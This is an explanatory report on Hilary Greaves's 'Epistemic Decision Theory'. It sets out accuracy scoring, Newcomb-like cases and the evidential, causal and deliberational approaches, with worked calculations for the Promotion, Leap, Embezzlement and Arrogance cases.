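# Hilary Greaves's "Epistemic Decision Theory": Newcomb-like cases and trade-offs in the accuracy of beliefs

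## Scoring credences by their accuracy, and the theories of choice Greaves borrows

Epistemic decision theory tries to explain rational belief with the tools that philosophers and economists use to explain rational action. Ordinary decision theory counts an act as rational if the agent can expect no alternative to serve her goals better. Epistemic decision theory considers only the epistemic goal of accuracy, and counts a state of opinion as rational if it serves that goal best. The philosopher Hilary Greaves tested the idea in "Epistemic Decision Theory", published in *Mind* in 2013.

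The idea is appealing because, if accuracy is the goal of belief, it seems odd for a rule of rationality to forbid the opinions that someone can expect to be most accurate. But people's opinions sometimes affect the facts they are about, or at least correlate with them. A patient's confidence that she will recover may speed her recovery, or may just be a symptom of good health. Earlier work had mostly left out such cases, but Greaves included them and asked whether any version of the theory would still pick out the opinions that strike people as rational.

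### Measuring accuracy

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability, so that credence in rain and credence in no rain add up to 1. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to the proposition's truth-value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. If it rains, a credence of 0.8 in rain is more accurate than a credence of 0.6. An epistemic utility function uses accuracy to give a numerical score for how good a set of credences is in a given state of the world.

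Such a number could also reward credences for fitting the evidence or cohering with one another, which would make it a "thick" epistemic utility. Greaves chooses a "thin" one, which counts only accuracy, because she wants the theory to explain, for example, why people should respect their evidence. Deriving that rule from a utility function that already rewards respect for evidence would assume what it was meant to explain. A derivation from a thin utility would be worth having, but it would also have to account for more. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* points out, if accuracy is the only basic value, then any other virtue of a credence must derive from it.

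It matters a good deal how one measures closeness. Take someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.7, and ask how well she should expect other credences to do. The quadratic score, also called the Brier score, penalises a credence by its squared distance from the truth-value, so a credence of q costs (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it stays dry. Her expected penalty is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q²

which multiplies out to 0.21 + (q − 0.7)². The second term vanishes when q is 0.7, so the credence she already has comes out best, with an expected penalty of 0.21. Moving to 0.9 would raise it to 0.25, and certainty of rain would raise it to 0.30.

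If the penalty is the distance itself rather than its square, the expected penalty becomes 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, which falls until q reaches 1. Certainty of rain has an expected penalty of 0.30, against 0.42 for her original credence of 0.7. Someone who cared about accuracy in this sense would have reason to become certain of rain without any new evidence.

Unlike plain distance, the quadratic score is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that anyone with coherent credences expects her own to score best. Most philosophers in this literature require measures to be proper, and James Joyce has an argument for this requirement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out. If a measure is improper, then someone with certain coherent credences expects an alternative to score at least as well. She could rationally switch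 to it, so her present credences cannot be the only rational response to any evidence. But Joyce holds that every coherent set of credences is the only rational response to some body of evidence, so no improper measure is legitimate. The argument depends mostly on this premise about evidence. Alan Hájek has criticised the argument, and Richard Pettigrew has defended it.

### The theory modelled on Savage

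The simplest epistemic decision theory copies the account of choice in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). It treats the adopting of a set of credences as an epistemic act, something to assess as if it were a choice, though nobody need suppose that people can pick their beliefs at will. Write p for the agent's present credences, q for the set she is considering, s for a state of the world and u(q, s) for the epistemic utility of q in that state. The expected epistemic utility of q is then

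EU(q) = Σ p(s) · u(q, s)

where the sum runs over all the states. The rational credences are the ones for which this comes out highest. (With the quadratic score, u is simply the penalty with a minus sign in front.)

This simple framework had already been successful before 2013. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, applied it to learning. Conditionalisation is the standard Bayesian rule for responding to evidence. Under this rule, after learning E, an agent's new credence in any proposition X equals their old credence in X given E, which is p(X and E) divided by p(E). Greaves and Wallace proved that, under certain conditions, mainly propriety, this is the only updating rule that maximises expected epistemic utility.

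To see why, suppose someone's credence in rain is 0.5, and she knows that her barometer falls before 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. Before looking, she considers how to respond to each reading. If she plans to conditionalize, her credence in rain will be 0.8 if the barometer has fallen and 0.2 if it hasn't, and her expected quadratic penalty is 0.16. If she plans to ignore the barometer and stay at 0.5, it is 0.25. If she plans to trust it completely and move to 1 or 0, it is 0.20. Conditionalizing does best because the part of her expectation that covers a fallen barometer weights rain and dry weather 0.8 to 0.2, and with those weights a proper score is best in expectation at a credence of exactly 0.8. The proof generalises this reasoning.

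A related argument supports coherence. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in X and 0.6 in not-X gets a total quadratic penalty of 0.52 whether or not X is true. If she gave each 0.5, her penalty would be 0.50 either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the general theorem that, for any continuous and proper measure, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that scores better in every possible state.

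The Savage-style theory gives no grounds for criticising a bad starting point. Propriety guarantees that anyone with coherent credences expects her own to score best, so under the formula she should keep them unless she gets new evidence. If one person is 0.9 confident of rain and her neighbour is 0.2 confident, both should stay that way. This is tolerable when forecasts don't affect the weather (other rules might narrow down the starting points), but it is much harder to accept when the credence itself helps determine the facts.

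The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case of this sort, which it traces to work by Greaves and others. A mind-reader controls whether X is true. If a person's credences are exactly 0.8 in X and 0.1 in not-X, an incoherent pair, the mind-reader makes X true. If she has any other credences, he makes X false when her credence in X is above 0.5, and true when it is 0.5 or lower. Suppose she knows this and has credences of 0.85 in X and 0.15 in not-X. Her penalty is lower than the incoherent pair's in each state: 0.045 against 0.05 if X is true, and 1.445 against 1.45 if X is false. But because she holds these credences, the mind-reader makes X false, so her penalty is 1.445, whereas with the incoherent pair it would have been 0.05. Coherent credences of 0.5 in each proposition would also do far better, with a penalty of 0.50. The Savage-style formula puts her expected penalty at 0.255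 and recommends no change. It goes wrong because it uses the same p(s) whichever q she considers.

### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists had long known of this fault from the theory of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. He should weigh each outcome of an act by its probability *if he does the act*, though decision theorists still disagree about what that "if" means.

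The two main answers differ on Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick brought into philosophy in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already guessed her choice, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that one, and nothing if he expected her to take both. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use a version in which the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

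| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory reads the "if" as ordinary conditional probability, the probability of the state given that she performs the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(s | A) · u(A, s)

Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so that choice has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is strong evidence that the million isn't there, so that choice has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. On this theory she should take one box. With these sums of money, the same is true for any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

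Causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about. In David Lewis's formulation the agent divides her credence among *dependency hypotheses*, each a full account of how the things she cares about do and don't depend causally on what she does now. Writing K for such a hypothesis, the formula is

EU(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K)

In Newcomb's problem, either the million is in the opaque box whatever she does, or that box is empty whatever she does. If her credence in the first hypothesis is m, taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $1,000,000 × m. Taking both boxes always gets her $1,000 more, so its expected value is $1,000,000 × m + $1,000, which is higher for every value of m.

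MacDermott and colleagues distinguish the two theories by the data each requires. An evidential theorist could get her probabilities by watching how similar people choose and how they fare. A causal theorist would want a randomised trial, in which an experimenter assigns people to take one box or two and the predictor can't foresee the assignment. One-boxers are rich in the observational data, but the trial removes the link between choice and prediction.

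Philosophers still disagree about who is right. One-boxers point out that they nearly always leave with a million, while two-boxers almost never do. Causal decision theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that anyone who took one box and found the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both. In PhilPapers' 2020 *Survey Results*, 39% of the 1,071 respondents with a view on the question accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31% towards one, and most of the rest gave some other answer. Among the 48 decision theorists, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% one, though Arif Ahmed, for instance, has defended the evidential theory in a book.

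In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) notes that 57 years of debate over Newcomb's problem have not produced a consensus. He argues for taking two boxes in any version that could really happen, where the predictor relies on statistical patterns. He thinks a near-perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. The agent then couldn't tell whether she was the real chooser or the simulation whose choice fixes the prediction, so even the causal theory would favour taking one box.

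Greaves sides with the causal theory. A committed one-boxer may disagree, and could fairly ask for an independent reason to prefer the causal approach for choices between credences.

### From acts to credences

Both formulas carry over to belief once the act is the adopting of a set of credences q and the utility is epistemic. The evidential version of epistemic decision theory weighs each state by its probability given that the agent adopts q:

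EU(q) = Σ p(s | q) · u(q, s)

The causal version weighs outcomes by what adopting q would bring about:

EU(q) = Σ p(K) · u(q, K)

K describes how the truth of the propositions depends on the credences she adopts. If K fixes only the chances of the states, u(q, K) is the average epistemic utility of q, weighted by those chances.

If the agent's credences neither influence the facts nor indicate anything about them, both formulas give the same results as the Savage-style one, so they keep its earlier successes. In the mind-reader's case, both correctly give credences of 0.85 and 0.15 an inaccuracy score of 1.445. Both also recommend the incoherent pair, an early sign that pursuing accuracy can lead to strange results. The two formulas disagree only when a credence is a sign of some fact without causing it, as one-boxing is a sign of the million. Greaves also considers a deliberational version,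 which adds to the causal one the requirement that the choice still look best once the agent expects to make it.

Greaves judges all of these theories by whether their recommendations match what people find rational on reflection, using five invented cases: Promotion, Leap, Embezzlement, Arrogance and Imps. In all five, the agent's credences are linked to the facts. Imps also includes an epistemic bribe, in which the agent can gain overall accuracy by adopting a credence that goes against the evidence.

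## Promotion and Leap: when a credence changes the chance of what it is about

In Greaves's Promotion case, Alice is up for promotion, but her boss is insecure and prefers to promote people who seem unsure of themselves. Alice is very bad at acting, so she seems unsure only if she is. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x. In Leap, Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, and confidence helps him jump. If his credence that he will clear it is x, his chance of clearing it is also x. Alice and Bob each know how their chance of success depends on their credence.

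The evidential and causal versions of epistemic decision theory agree about both cases, because the agent's credence is evidence about the outcome only through its effect on the outcome's chance. The probability that Alice gets promoted, given that she adopts credence q, is 1 − q, and this is also the chance of promotion that adopting q would bring about. She is certain of this dependence, so the causal formula involves only one dependency hypothesis. The deliberational version gives the same answers, since learning which credence she is about to adopt wouldn't teach Alice anything new about how her chances depend on it.

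### Finding the best credence

With the quadratic score, Alice's credence q costs her (1 − q)² if she gets the promotion, which has a chance of 1 − q, and q² if she doesn't, which has a chance of q. Her expected epistemic utility is therefore

EU(q) = −(1 − q)³ − q³

which multiplies out to −0.25 − 3(q − 0.5)². This is highest when q is 1/2. For Bob the chance of success is q itself, so

EU(q) = −q(1 − q)² − (1 − q)q² = −q(1 − q)

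which is highest when q is 0 or 1. The credence that is best for Alice is the worst one for Bob.

| Credence | Alice's chance of promotion | Alice's expected penalty | Bob's chance of success | Bob's expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.4375 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

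It helps to split the penalty in two. If an event has chance c, the expected quadratic penalty for a credence of q is

c(1 − c) + (q − c)²

The first part measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest when the chance is 0.5 and zero when the chance is 0 or 1, and knowing the chance exactly does not reduce it. The second part measures the mismatch between credence and chance. A weather forecaster controls only this mismatch, but Alice and Bob also influence how predictable the event is.

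Alice's credence matches her chance of promotion when both are 1/2. If she raises her credence by d, her chance falls by d, which opens a gap of 2d. The outcome is now a little more predictable, which lowers her expected inaccuracy by d², but the gap raises it by 4d², so she does worse overall. Bob's credence always matches his chance, so he can do better only by making the outcome more predictable, and he does best by making it certain. Being sure that he will fall is just as accurate as being sure that he will make the leap.

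The verdict on Promotion seems right. If Alice were 0.9 confident, she would know that her chance was 0.1. Her credence matches her known chance only if it is 1/2. Leap is harder, and Greaves has conflicting intuitions about it. One is that Bob should have a credence of 0 or 1, because only those are sure to match the truth. The other is that he could hold any credence without disagreeing with his evidence, because every credence matches the chance. Greaves considers the theory's answer acceptable because it captures the first intuition.

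Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, thinks it is the wrong answer. Her example is a yoga student who learns that her chance of managing a handstand will equal her credence that she will manage it. The student may have good evidence, from experience or even brain scans, that she tends to stay uncertain in such situations. What she has learned also favors neither success nor failure, so a credence of 0.5 looks reasonable. Carr adds that it would be odd if the same evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between.

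A defender of the extremes could reply that the theory is about accuracy, and that fitting the evidence is a separate matter. But Greaves wanted accuracy to explain why people should respect their evidence. If Carr is right about the handstand, pursuing accuracy and following the evidence lead to different credences, so that explanation faces a problem even in cases without an epistemic bribe.

### An uneven version of Promotion

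Promotion looks like a clear success for the theory largely because the matching credence happens to be exactly 1/2. Suppose the boss is less extreme, so that Alice's chance of promotion is 1 − x/2 if her credence is x. (This variant and the calculation are original to this report.) Her credence matches her chance only when x = 1 − x/2, which gives x = 2/3. The reasoning that favoured 1/2 in the original case then implies that she ought to have a credence of 2/3.

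Her expected penalty, however, is

(1 − q/2)(1 − q)² + (q/2)q² = 2q² − 2.5q + 1

Alice's expected inaccuracy is lowest when her credence q is 0.625, which makes her chance of promotion 0.6875. So the evidential and causal versions both favour a credence that Alice knows to be too low. At 2/3 her credence matches the chance, and her expected inaccuracy of 0.2222 comes entirely from the unpredictability of the outcome. At 0.625 the mismatch adds 0.0039, but the outcome is slightly easier to predict, so unpredictability contributes only 0.2148 and the total falls to 0.2188. The original case offers no such gain because a chance of 1/2 is already at the peak of unpredictability, where a small change in the chance makes almost no difference to it.

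The gain here is tiny, but the problem is general. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) studies forecasts that pull the chance towards themselves, as a prediction of inflation can when it prompts people to buy early. It proves that, under any strictly proper score (a proper score that allows no ties for best), a forecast that matches the chance it produces is never the best one unless that chance is 0, 1/2 or 1. Suppose the chance of high inflation is 0.7 if the forecaster predicts 0.7, and any other prediction moves it a quarter of the way from 0.7 towards that prediction. Under the quadratic score, her best prediction is 0.8, which raises the chance to only 0.725.

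In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) extended the result to many more ways a forecast might affect events. They found that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the resulting chance unless it is extreme. In their simulations with the quadratic score, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. They also noted that a single proposition is enough to produce the effect, whereas the agents in Greaves's paper who knowingly adopt incorrect beliefs have several propositions to trade off against one another.

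Changing the score can only partly fix this. Oesterheld and colleagues show that with two possible outcomes, and a limit on how strongly the forecast affects them, some proper scores bring the best forecast as close to the chance as one likes. But these scores make errors matter enormously more at some probabilities than at others, which would be a strange thing to build into the value of accuracy. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee an arbitrarily close match.

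### Judging a belief by how it fits the world

Another response keeps the quadratic score but changes what it assesses. In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein (2017) argue that Greaves conflates the question of whether *adopting* a credence would lead to accuracy with the question of whether a credence, once held, fits the world. They think only fit matters to epistemic rationality.

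Konek and Levinstein's argument starts from an example of Elizabeth Anscombe's. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. Actions are good when they change the world to fit what someone wants, while beliefs are good when they fit the world as it is. Konek and Levinstein hold that even when a belief changes the world and so becomes true, its epistemic value lies in being accurate, not in having caused what made it accurate.

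On their state-based account, a person is epistemically irrational if she prefers some other state of opinion to her own, or if her evidence means she ought to. She compares the alternatives while holding the facts fixed as they are given her actual credence. This sounds like the Savage-style theory, which allowed almost any starting point. But the state-based account also requires her to estimate accuracy using the chances where she knows them, even if her own credences disagree with them.

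If Alice has a credence of 0.9, she knows that this makes her chance 0.1. At that chance, a credence of 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.73, while a credence of 0.1 has an expected penalty of 0.09, so she ought to prefer 0.1. But if she moved to 0.1, her chance would rise to 0.9, and she ought then to prefer 0.9 again. A credence of 1/2 is the only one that gives her no reason to prefer another, so it is the only rational one. Bob's credence always equals his chance, so he never has reason to prefer a different credence, and any credence is rational for him. The account also forbids taking the bribe in Imps.

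These answers fit the intuitions at least as well as Greaves's. They match Carr's view of middling credences in Leap, and in the uneven version of Promotion the same test selects 2/3. Oesterheld and colleagues arrive at nearly the same test from the theory of forecasting. They call a forecast performatively stable if it scores best with the chances it produces held fixed. For strictly proper scores, the stable forecasts are exactly those that match the chances they produce.

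Konek and Levinstein also object to Greaves's decision to assess only epistemic acts. Building the Large Hadron Collider or reading your sister's diary might also make your beliefs more accurate, and the same formula could give the expected accuracy of either act, but you aren't epistemically irrational if you leave the diary alone. They see no reason to treat the act of adopting a credence differently. They regard all such assessments as practical ones, made for someone who happens to want accuracy the way another person might want apple pie. They also doubt that "the act of adopting a credence" refers to a single act. Someone might be able to reach the same credence by two mental processes with different effects on the facts, and the theory would then have to rank the processes.

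Greaves limits the theory to the choice between credences to avoid an objection from the philosopher Thomas Kelly. If rationality required you to pursue accuracy by every available means, it would be irrational not to count the blades of grass on your lawn, since counting them would give you an accurate belief that you now lack. Greaves avoids this absurd result by stipulation, which leaves open why accuracy should govern this one kind of act. The state-based account doesn't need the stipulation, because counting grass isn't a state of opinion.

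### When no credence is rational

A drawback of the account is that it can make an agent irrational whatever she believes, as Konek and Levinstein show with a modified version of Promotion. The boss will certainly promote Alice if her credence is below 1/2, and certainly won't if it is 1/2 or higher. If her credence is 0.3, she knows that she will be promoted and ought to prefer a credence of 1. If it is 0.7, she knows that she won't be promoted and ought to prefer a credence of 0.

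Konek and Levinstein accept this result and argue that practical rationality has dilemmas of the same kind. In their example, Betsy must push one of two buttons, which detect her preferences and put money into her bank account accordingly. If she prefers button A, A will pay $50 and B will pay $100. If she prefers B, A will pay $100 and B will pay $50. If she has no preference, A will pay $10 and B nothing. Whatever her preferences are, she ought to have different ones. Konek and Levinstein blame the world for this, and see no reason why a theory of rationality should guarantee a way out.

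The comparison will persuade only people who already accept that Betsy is bound to be irrational, since someone who thinks there must always be a rational option will probably want one for her too. But the dilemmas arise only in rather special cases. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if the chance varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast must equal the chance that results from it. For a single proposition, we can plot the chance against the forecast in a square. An unbroken curve from the left side to the right must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. Alice has no rational credence only because her boss's behaviour changes abruptly at a precise point. If it changed very steeply but smoothly, some credence near that point would be rational.

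Causal epistemic decision theory gives an answer in the modified case, though not an attractive one. A credence of exactly 1/2 has a penalty of 0.25, and every other credence has a larger one. For instance, a credence of 0.4 gets Alice the promotion but has a penalty of 0.36. So on this theory, she should be 1/2 confident of a promotion that this credence guarantees she won't get.

### What happens to the arguments for coherence

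Cases like the modified Promotion also threaten the results that had seemed the most secure in accuracy-first epistemology (the view that accuracy is the basic good of belief and that the rules of rational belief hold because they promote it). One is the argument for coherence, which relies on the theorem that incoherent credences always have a coherent alternative that scores better. In 2013, the year of Greaves's paper, the philosopher Michael Caie argued that accuracy sometimes requires incoherence.

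Caie's main examples are self-referential. Let H be the proposition that your credence in H is at most 0.5. The best coherent option is to have a credence of 0.5 in both H and not-H. H is then true, and the total penalty is 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.50. If you keep the 0.5 in H but lower your credence in not-H to 0, H is still true and the penalty is only 0.25. No other pair of credences does as well, but this pair is incoherent because it adds up to 0.5 rather than 1. Carr gives a version with the same penalties but no self-reference, in which the yoga student will manage her handstand if and only if her credence that she will is at most 0.5.

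The theorem still holds, but it helps as little here as it did in the mind-reader case. Credences of 0.75 and 0.25 have a lower penalty than the incoherent pair both if H is true (0.125 against 0.25) and if H is false (1.125 against 1.25). But anyone who adopted them would make H false and so receive the penalty of 1.125.

Carr concludes that the accuracy arguments use different notions of dominance and expected utility from the ordinary ones. In ordinary decision theory, one act dominates another if it leads to a better outcome whatever the facts outside the agent's control. The accuracy arguments compare credences at every possible world, including worlds where the agent doesn't have them. Their "expected accuracy" comes from the Savage-style formula, which leaves out any effect of adopting new credences. The student who is 0.5 confident of her handstand knows that a credence of 1 would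 turn out perfectly accurate, so it is hard to see how this formula could give the inaccuracy she expects from that credence. It assigns a credence of 1 an expected penalty of 0.5, which is worse than the 0.25 for staying at 0.5.

Carr thinks this leaves a choice between the ordinary notions and the special ones. With the ordinary notions, accuracy really is the goal, but coherence and conditionalization are no longer always rational. Both rules can be kept by using the special notions, but then the goal of accuracy no longer explains why anyone should follow them. She prefers to keep the rules and says that their defenders still need to explain the mathematics.

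Konek and Levinstein think that accuracy can still justify the rules of rational belief. Suppose you want to give your partner a birthday present she wants. You can find out what she wants and buy it, or you can buy socks and slip her a pill that makes her want socks. The pill may well produce a better match between present and desire, but it isn't a good way to choose a present. Similarly, they say, the rules of rational belief are good means to accuracy when a person pursues it by fitting her credences to the world, even if she could sometimes be more accurate by changing the world to fit her credences.

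The socks example makes the distinction vivid. But people have an obvious reason to object to the pill, since they care about what their partner wants now and not just about the match. If accuracy is the only thing that makes a belief good, the corresponding reason is less clear. Konek and Levinstein rely on the idea that beliefs are supposed to fit the world, and a critic who wanted accuracy alone to justify the rules could fairly say that much of the justification now comes from this idea.

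## Embezzlement and Arrogance: when a credence is only evidence

Alice's and Bob's beliefs affect their chances of success. In Greaves's Embezzlement and Arrogance cases, the agent's credence is evidence about the facts but does not affect them. The evidential and causal versions of epistemic decision theory give different verdicts in these cases.

### The colleague and the files

Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague has embezzled money. She must settle on credences in his guilt and in n statements, one from each of n informative files. The colleague has had access to the files and is very good at predicting what Charlie will believe. If he predicted that her credence in his guilt would be x, there was a chance of x that he scrambled the files, by tossing a fair coin for each one and negating its statement if the coin landed heads. Every statement is true if he left the files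 alone, and each has a one-half chance of being true if he scrambled them, so the chance that any given statement is true is 1 − x/2.

By the time Charlie makes up her mind, the colleague has already scrambled the files or left them alone. Her situation corresponds closely to Newcomb's problem:

| Newcomb's problem | Embezzlement |
|---|---|
| The predictor | The colleague |
| Taking both boxes | Being certain of his guilt |
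| Taking only the opaque box | Having a credence of 0 in his guilt |
| The extra $1,000 | Being right about his guilt |
| The million in the opaque box | Files that he left alone |

Greaves points out that the argument for taking both boxes also applies here. Suppose there are ten files and Charlie trusts them completely. If the colleague left them alone, her penalty is 0 for being certain of his guilt and 1 for denying it. If he scrambled them, her expected penalty is 5 for being certain and 6 for denying it. Whatever he did, and whatever credences she has in the statements, believing what her evidence proves lowers her penalty by 1.

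### When denial pays on the evidential version

The evidential version weighs each outcome by its probability given the credences she adopts. If we treat the colleague's predictions as perfect, then given that Charlie adopts a credence of g in his guilt, each statement has a probability of 1 − g/2. With the quadratic score, her best credence in each statement is also 1 − g/2, which leaves an expected penalty of (1 − g/2)(g/2). She is certain to lose (1 − g)² on the question of guilt, since he is guilty. Her expected epistemic utility is therefore

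EU(g) = −(1 − g)² − n(1 − g/2)(g/2)

which simplifies to

EU(g) = −1 + (2 − n/2)(g − g²/2)

The last bracket rises steadily from 0 to 1/2 as g goes from 0 to 1, so the best value of g depends only on the sign of 2 − n/2. Charlie should be certain of her colleague's guilt if there are fewer than four files, and have a credence of 0 in it if there are more than four. With exactly four, every credence does equally well.

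| Number of files | Expected penalty if certain of guilt | Expected penalty at a credence of 0.5 | Expected penalty if she denies guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.125 | 1 |
| 100 | 25 | 19 | 1 |

Greaves counts this as a decisive failure of the evidential version. Charlie has proof that her colleague is guilty, and it seems absurd that whether she believes it should depend on the number of files in his office.

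The threshold of four depends on scoring only guilt and the n statements. In *Accuracy and the Imps*, Joyce and Weatherson (2019) argue that a defender of accuracy should also count every compound of these propositions, such as "he is guilty and the first statement is true". Their target is the similar trade-off in Imps, but the point also applies to Charlie. They prove that, with the quadratic score, counting all the compounds ranks coherent credences in the same order as counting only the complete descriptions of the facts. With ten files, there are 2,048 such descriptions. Scored over them, outright denial of guilt has a penalty of 2 and certainty of guilt has an expected penalty of just under 1, so denial no longer does better.

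Even so, on the evidential version Charlie should still doubt something she has proof of. If her credence in his guilt is 1/2, and she treats his guilt as independent of what the files contain, her expected penalty over the same descriptions is about 0.87. Doubting his guilt adds to the penalty, but the lower risk of scrambling makes the contents of the files easier to guess, which reduces the penalty by more. Joyce and Weatherson claim only to rule out trades that require certainty in a complete description that is false, and they suspect that smaller departures from the evidence will often improve accuracy.

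The evidential verdict also requires the colleague to be good at predicting when Charlie will reject what her evidence conclusively supports. Anyone could predict that a sensible person will believe conclusive evidence, but a colleague who always predicted this would scramble the files every time, and Charlie's denying his guilt would then be no sign that he had left them alone. If there are ten files, and only her beliefs about his guilt and the statements in the files are scored, denial beats certainty only if he leaves the files alone in more than about 63% of the cases in which she denies his guilt.

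### The causal verdict

On the causal version, Charlie divides her credence between two dependency hypotheses: that the colleague scrambled the files, and that he left them alone. Call her credence that he scrambled them s. This stays the same whichever credences she considers adopting, because none of them would affect what he did. If f is her credence in each statement, then

EU(g, f) = −(1 − g)² − n[(s/2)(1 − s/2) + (f − 1 + s/2)²]

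Only the first term involves g, so she should be certain of his guilt no matter how many files there are. Her best credence in each statement is 1 − s/2.

Suppose that before making up her mind she thinks there is only a 20% chance that he scrambled the files (s = 0.2). The formula then recommends a credence of 0.9 in each statement. But when she notices that she is about to be certain of his guilt, she has strong evidence that he predicted this, so s rises to nearly 1. Her expected penalty for a credence of 0.9 is now about 0.41 per statement, compared with 0.25 for a credence of 1/2. So she ends up certain of his guilt and about 1/2 confident in each statement, which most people would think reasonable.

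In *No Regrets* (2007), Frank Arntzenius argues that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee that she will regret her decision, and that standard evidential decision theory violates this principle while standard causal decision theory doesn't. The principle fits Charlie's case. If she denies her colleague's guilt, she can foresee that she will wish she had been certain of it once she finds out what he did with the files, whatever that was.

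### Arrogance and the Psychopath Button

Dennis wonders whether he is arrogant. He thinks arrogant people tend not to see themselves that way, so he takes a low credence that he is arrogant as evidence that he is. Given that he will adopt a credence of x, the probability that he is arrogant is 1 − x. The probabilities are the same as Alice's in Promotion, but Dennis can't make himself less arrogant by changing his credence.

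The evidential version treats the two cases alike and recommends a credence of 1/2. On the causal version, Dennis judges every option by his present credence, since adopting another wouldn't affect whether he is arrogant. The quadratic score is proper, so he should keep whatever credence he has. But if he settles on 0.3, that is evidence that he is arrogant, and the probability that he is becomes 0.7. The expected penalty is then 0.37 for a credence of 0.3 and 0.21 for a credence of 0.7, so 0.7 looks better. If he switches to 0.7, that is evidence that he is probably not arrogant, and 0.3 looks best again.

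Greaves modelled the case on the Psychopath Button, which Andy Egan published in 2007 as a counterexample to causal decision theory. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but not as much as he would hate to die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Suppose pressing is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −90 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. Before deciding, he thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, so pressing has an expected value of 9. But if he decides to press, he will think the chance is, say, 95%, and the expected value will fall to −85. Egan thought pressing was obviously irrational.

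Philosophers dispute how much this shows. Wolfgang Schwarz denies that causal decision theory would lead a rational person to press the button. He thinks Paul should become undecided about what to do and unsure whether he is a psychopath. Bales (2020) argues that Egan's objection fails given one account of what an agent's options are and a popular view of intentions. Ahmed, who prefers evidential decision theory, argues in *Smokers and psychos* (2010) that Egan's examples add nothing to whatever argument Newcomb's problem already provides against causal decision theory.

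### Deliberating until the choice is stable

The deliberational version deals with this instability by letting the agent take account of what her own deliberation reveals. It comes from Brian Skyrms, who had an early version in 1982, as *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* notes, and Arntzenius later took it up. Khan (2023) explains the procedure in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. The agent starts with some probability of choosing each option, works out their expected utilities, and becomes a little more inclined towards the better one. Her new inclination is evidence about the world, so she updates her probabilities and repeats the process. She stops when she is certain to choose one option or when further thought would no longer move her.

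In a simple version of this, Dennis starts out leaning towards 0.3, which makes 0.7 look best. If he moves a quarter of the way there, he reaches 0.4, and 0.6 now looks best. Moving a quarter of the way again takes him to 0.45, then 0.475, and so on towards 1/2.

No credence other than 1/2 is stable. If Dennis is certain that he will adopt x, his probability of being arrogant is 1 − x, and under the quadratic score the uniquely best credence is then 1 − x. His choice still looks best only if x = 1 − x, so x must be 1/2. He also cannot reach equilibrium while inclined towards several credences. Any mixture of inclinations gives him a single probability of being arrogant, and only one credence is best for that probability, so his inclinations would still shift towards it.

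Paul's deliberation ends differently. Pressing and not pressing are equally good when he thinks there is a 10% chance that he is a psychopath, which happens when he is about 10% likely to press. Some theorists describe this as a "mixed act", pressing with a probability of 10%. Greaves has doubts about mixed acts, and they are puzzling. Khan explains that James Joyce treats a mixed act as a real option if the agent has a chance device to make the final choice for her, whereas for Skyrms she has only the pure acts and is undecided. If Paul is undecided, he still has to press the button or leave it alone. Dennis doesn't have this problem, because a credence of 1/2 is an ordinary state of opinion that he can be in, not a mixture of 0 and 1.

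In Arrogance, the evidential and deliberational versions agree only because the numbers are symmetric. Suppose that a credence of x indicates a probability of 1 − x/2. The deliberational version then gives 2/3, the only credence that equals the probability it indicates. The evidential formula is the same as in the uneven version of Promotion, so it gives 0.625, although Dennis would know that this was too low. Here the deliberational version fits the evidence exactly, which it did not do when Alice's credence really changed her chances.

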